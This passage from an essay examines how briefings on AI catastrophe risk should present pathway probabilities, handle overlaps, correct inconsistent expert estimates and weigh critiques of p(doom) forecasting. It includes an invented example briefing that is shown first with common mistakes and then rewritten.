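This suggests that when analysts add a new pathway to a briefing, they should take its probability out of the residual category before raising the total. Suppose the residual category holds 1% and an analyst identifies a new pathway with a probability of 0.4%, which doesn't overlap with the others. The residual should fall to 0.6% and the total should stay the same. If the new pathway has a probability of 3%, the residual was too small, and the analyst should raise the total and explain why. Without this rule, the total will rise each time somebody identifies a new pathway. Nobody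 seems to have tested whether analysts would follow this rule.

### Overlaps, ranges and comparisons

A briefing should give both the probability of each pathway and the risk that closing it would remove, because the two can differ greatly. But more numbers can confuse readers, as an extra figure seems to have done in the second experiment by Elga and colleagues, so most readers will probably use no more than one extra column.

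A briefing that gives a range of probabilities should state whose disagreement the range describes. In the Institute's project, the midpoint between the two groups' medians for an existential catastrophe by 2100 is about 10%, which is far from either median. The groups' medians were much closer, at 30% and 40%, on the broader question of whether AI would have severe negative effects on humanity within 1,000 years. A briefing that gave only the figures for 2100 would hide that much of the dispute is about when harm would occur and how severe it would be.

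Risks given for comparison help readers judge whether a number is large, but they can also change readers' answers, as they probably did when the Institute showed the public examples such as lightning strikes. An author can make AI look dangerous by comparing it with lightning, or minor by choosing a more likely disaster.

The fairest comparison uses the same threshold, deadline and judges. The Institute's paired forecasts, one for an AI catastrophe and one for a catastrophe from any cause, do this. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) quotes the pair of forecasts AI models made for 2050, in which the probability of an AI catastrophe had fallen from 6% at launch to below 5%.

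### Whole plans instead of separate projects

Elga and colleagues suggest showing officials complete budget plans, each labelled with its effect on the overall risk, instead of listing each project with its own cost and benefit. Shoppers can compare groceries by price per ounce, because a good price for rice is a good price whatever else is in the cart. But the value of reducing one threat to survival depends on what happens to the others, so officials given a list of projects would have to work out the combined effect themselves.

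The experiments did not test this idea; they showed only that describing single projects in other ways didn't help. It is still promising, because it removes the step that participants handled badly. But it gives more power to whoever draws up the plans, since officials can choose only from the plans they are shown. The calculation behind the labels must also account for overlap.

### When the numbers don't add up

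Analysts can also correct inconsistent estimates after collecting them. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, tested this with 50 British intelligence analysts. Each read about a detained man from one of four tribes and saw the size of each tribe and 12 clues, such as the man's age and the languages he spoke. The researchers could calculate the correct probabilities from this information.

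Half of the analysts used the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which involves checking every piece of evidence against every hypothesis. American and British intelligence handbooks recommend it. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the total averaged 177% among analysts who used the technique and 154% among those who didn't. When the same analysts judged only whether the man was from a friendly or a hostile tribe, their two probabilities added up to roughly 100%.

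The researchers then *coherentized* the answers, replacing them with the closest set of numbers that obeys the rules of probability. Answers of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, for instance, become 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. Coherentizing alone reduced the average error from 23 percentage points to 15. Averaging the corrected answers across analysts brought the total reduction to 61%. Averaging cut the error of randomly generated answers by a similar amount, so most of the gain from averaging probably came from smoothing out noise.

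Probability judgements about AI pathways are harder to correct, because the pathways can overlap and nobody knows what the probabilities should add up to. Only outright contradictions are easy to spot, such as when an expert puts the total risk at 5% but misuse alone at 8%. The closest consistent answer is 6.5% for both, but that doesn't show which original estimate was wrong, so an analyst should ask the expert before adjusting anything.

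Overlap can't justify every case in which the parts add up to more than the whole, however. Mandel and colleagues cite an earlier study in which students' forecasts for terrorist attacks by Al Qaeda and by others added up to 2.4 times their forecast for any terrorist attack. Two parts can add up to at most twice the whole, because neither can be more probable than the whole.

Some researchers give more weight to people whose answers are more consistent. In *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022) found that more consistent judgements tended to be more accurate among novice, occasional and expert poker players. Relying on this for AI would be risky, because someone who answers 0% to every question is perfectly consistent.

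Training may be an easier remedy. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, Mandel (2015) briefly taught 43 analysts how to organise information, and their probabilities then came closer to adding up correctly. They were tested immediately afterwards, so the study doesn't show how long the improvement lasted.

Analysts could also ask experts how many times more likely one pathway is than another. According to *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments*, earlier work found advantages in deriving probabilities from these relative judgements. Such judgements might suit AI pathways, because experts may be better at comparing two dangers than at estimating the size of either.

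### One briefing, written twice

Here is an invented briefing that makes most of the mistakes described above:

> AI could cause a global catastrophe in at least five ways: engineered pandemics (3%), cyberattacks on power and water (2%), terrorist drone attacks (1%), systems that escape human control (5%) and wars that AI makes deadlier (4%). The total risk is 15%. The Misuse Programme would cost $60 million and eliminate the first three, reducing the total by 6 percentage points.

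This version has no deadline and no definition of a catastrophe. Three of the five entries are about misuse, which could lead people to give it a larger share of a budget. The 15% is a plain sum, and the claim about the programme depends on it.

The new version uses the 100 imagined futures from the previous section, in which the three broad pathways often coincide, and adds one future with a catastrophe that nobody listed:

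> This page concerns the risk that AI causes a global catastrophe by 2050 if present policies continue. A catastrophe means an event that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. Our central estimate is 10 in 100, and individual experts' estimates range from 1 to 30 in 100. In the other 90 of 100 possible futures, AI causes no catastrophe because progress stalls, governments restrict dangerous systems, developers build systems that behave as intended, or people catch failures in time. The same experts put the risk of such an event from any cause, including AI, at 13 in 100.

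| Pathway | Futures in which it would cause a catastrophe | Futures in which only this pathway would |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 6 | 2 |
| Loss of control | 5 | 1 |
| War that AI makes deadlier | 4 | 1 |
| Any other way | 1 | 1 |

> The middle column adds up to more than 10 because more than one pathway would cause a catastrophe in five of the futures.

| Plan for $60 million | Total risk afterwards |
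|---|---|
| Spend nothing | 10 in 100 |
| Spend everything on stopping misuse | 8 in 100 |
| Spend half on misuse and half on loss of control | 8 in 100 |
| Spend everything on an agreement to slow the race between developers | 7 in 100 |

The last table assumes that the full budget would completely close either the misuse or the loss-of-control pathway, and that half the budget would close either one in half of the futures. It also assumes that the two half-budget efforts would succeed independently, and that the agreement would prevent a third of the catastrophes from the three named pathways.

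The new layout changes the ranking of the plans. Someone who added up the reductions across the pathways would credit the misuse plan with 6 points, the divided plan with 5.5 and the agreement with 5. But the agreement reduces total risk by 3 points, while each of the other plans reduces it by 2.

Before using such a page, an office could check that a few readers understand it by asking them how far the total would fall if misuse became impossible. A reader who answers 6 has misread the page.

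### Are such numbers fit for policy?

The second briefing is clearer than the first, but it contains more numbers, and in a real briefing nearly all of them would be guesses. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not act on guesses of this kind. They see three ways for a forecaster to persuade a sceptic:

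- **Past cases.** Insurers can count accidents among similar drivers. Nobody can do the same for human extinction by AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are too different to serve as substitutes.
- **A reliable theory.** Physics allows scientists to estimate the risk of an asteroid impact, but there is no comparable theory of how AI and society will develop.
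- **Personal judgement.** This leaves the forecaster's own estimate, which carries no authority by itself.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to forecasts of existential risk is partly about democracy. Some AI policies, such as a ban on releasing models that anyone can download and modify, place a heavy burden on particular people. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a government owes those people an explanation, and that it should not restrict freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. When they reissued the essay in 2026, they stressed that they favour numerical forecasting in general and that Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

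The philosopher Carissa Véliz draws a similar conclusion from the disagreement among forecasters. In *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (The Irish Times, 2026), she contrasts one group's estimate of a 30.5% chance that a catastrophe kills most of humanity by 2200 with another group's estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100, and suggests that we can't learn much about the world from such predictions. The estimates cover different events and dates, which explains some of the gap but surely not all of it.

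Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). She pointed out that everyone who discusses policy makes forecasts, and that people interpret words such as "negligible" very differently. Numbers let readers see where people disagree and how opinion changes. On December 15, 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The figure rose to 45% on January 28 and 70% on February 11, and Russia invaded on February 24. News articles from the same weeks gave conflicting indications of whether Russia would invade.

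The Ukraine example supports using forecasts for events that are near and have some precedents. It is much weaker evidence for forecasts of extinction, which nobody will be able to score. Hickman argues more convincingly that policymakers gain more from identifying the events that would come before a catastrophe than from knowing the exact spread of p(doom) figures.

She also gives an example that shows both how useful numbers are and how easily people get them wrong. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand if that attack happened. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching a one-in-a-thousand risk already contributes one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total. Someone who had used only words might never have noticed the inconsistency.

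Estimates for pathways are useful for finding contradictions and comparing plans, but a costly policy should not depend on whether the total is 8% or 12%. Stating the lowest risk at which a plan would be worthwhile can reduce that dependence. Suppose officials would pay $30 million to remove one percentage point of risk. The $60 million agreement removes a third of the risk from the named pathways, so it is worth the money if their combined risk is at least 6%. Experts whose estimates range from 8% to 20% can then support the same plan.

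Other critics would keep the pathways but drop most of the numbers. Harford retells a story from the scenario planner Kees van der Heijden about a mainframe maker that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never seriously considered whether mainframes or laptops and game consoles would supply it. Even an accurate forecast would not have helped the company. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* calls for close examination of the pathways and the assumptions behind the figures, and predicts that this will reveal familiar dangers with readily available remedies.

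In *The Doom Franchise*, Recht (2026) warns that charts and simulations can make predictions of doom seem objective when they aren't. He compares AI forecasts with the computer models of the 1970s that predicted environmental collapse from population growth. His criticism also applies to the table of futures above, whose neat layout could make guesses look like measurements. A real briefing should therefore name the people who made the guesses.

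### Doing without a single probability

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes replacing the single probability with separate measures of evidence and ignorance. If you have seen three faces of a die, one with a star and two blank, the evidence that a star will come up, which Lohn calls *Belief*, is 1/6 because you know of one star. All three unseen faces could also have stars, so the *Plausibility* of a star is 4/6. If you had to name a probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three faces you have seen has a star.

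Lohn represents an expert's view as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. An expert who says "25%" might mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], with no ignorance, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], in which the evidence for catastrophe is still a third as strong as the evidence against it but almost everything is unknown. An official would probably want to respond differently to the two.

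Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. These questions would be easy to add to a briefing on pathways. Biological misuse and gradual loss of control, for example, could have the same probability but very different amounts of evidence behind them.

Difficulties arise when analysts combine experts' answers. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If they don't know whether the rest should count for or against a catastrophe, their combined Belief is 32%. If they assign the rest to no catastrophe, their combined Belief is about 3% or 4%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange results and that these measures may be no more accurate than probabilities, because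 experts are still putting numbers on things they don't know.

Giving each AI pathway its own Plausibility would also count the same ignorance repeatedly, so the total would look even more alarming than a sum of ordinary probabilities. For example, suppose each unseen face of the die might have a star or a moon. The Plausibility of a star is 4/6 and that of a moon is 3/6, but that of "a star or a moon" is only 4/6, because the same unseen faces count towards both.

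Carpenter and colleagues keep probabilities but have insurance underwriters produce them. One team writes detailed stories of catastrophes, and the underwriters separately estimate how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. Carpenter and colleagues model this on an American government exercise in which insurers estimate their losses from an imagined terrorist attack. In the 2024 exercise, the imagined attack was a car bomb that spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta.

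The method gives underwriters something definite to price, and separating the two teams should stop the writers from arguing for a particular number. But the government exercise is mainly about losses, which are much easier to estimate than probabilities. A bomb at that corner at 11 a.m. on a given day is extremely unlikely, so underwriters need to judge the probability of the wider class of attacks it represents. If they judge the story itself, its detail may make it seem more likely than it is. Carpenter and colleagues point out that categories must not overlap if analysts are to combine them. They support the process with a mathematical model, not a trial with real underwriters.

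For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 specialists and three skilled generalist forecasters about which earlier events would change their estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions, and eight forecasters then judged how likely each event was and how much it would change their estimate. One question was whether, by 2030, AI systems will do something like freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year.

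By this measure, the new questions about events by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular questions on forecasting sites. They are also useful to officials because they describe things a government can watch for. The branches divide the future by whether a warning sign appears, so they can't overlap, and a forecaster's answers can be checked against that person's overall estimate.

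The sample was small, the process took a lot of work, and some answers were quick judgements about very small probabilities. The Institute also admits, about its related project, that it doesn't know how strongly its warning signs are correlated, so it can't tell how people would react if several appeared together. AI forecasters may eventually make such trees less work to build. They now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts first among the abilities researchers still need to test.

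### Is it fair to choose a split because it raises concern?

A campaigner who knows about the unpacking effect could list pathways to make people more worried, and an official could do the same to get funding.

The case for listing pathways is that no wording is neutral and that a list corrects a known error, since people often neglect dangers that nobody has named. Even the phrase "an AI catastrophe" may leave people thinking of a film robot. Tversky and Koehler found that estimates of deaths from natural causes were closer to the truth when people judged the causes separately. Carpenter and colleagues describe the *Lucretius problem*, the tendency to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen. American insurers made this assumption about terrorism before 2001.

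The case against is that the author has chosen the wording for its effect, not its accuracy. Researchers could check estimates of natural deaths against records, but nobody can check whether the public worries too little about AI. A rise in concern doesn't show that people were neglecting the danger, because the wording would also raise concern among people who had been worrying the right amount or too much. Hill's planners mostly went back to their original figure, which suggests that a list can move people to a number they don't accept. More concern about AI could also draw attention away from other risks, and Harford thinks AI is already distracting people from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

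Intention alone doesn't settle the matter, since an author can choose an accurate list for a selfish reason. It matters more whether the author has evidence, apart from readers' reactions to the list, that people had neglected a pathway. If a survey showed that most people had never considered misuse, for example, telling them about it would be ordinary education. It also matters whether readers can see both the packed and unpacked estimates. Printing them side by side, with a sentence on why they differ, helps readers resist the effect.

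The standard should be stricter for a civil servant than for a campaigner, because readers expect a campaigner to argue for one side. It should also apply equally to people who want to raise concern and people who want to lower it. A company could describe loss of control as ten steps that must all happen, assign each a modest probability and multiply them to get a tiny overall probability. Anyone who would call that manipulation should judge a list of frightening pathways by the same standard.
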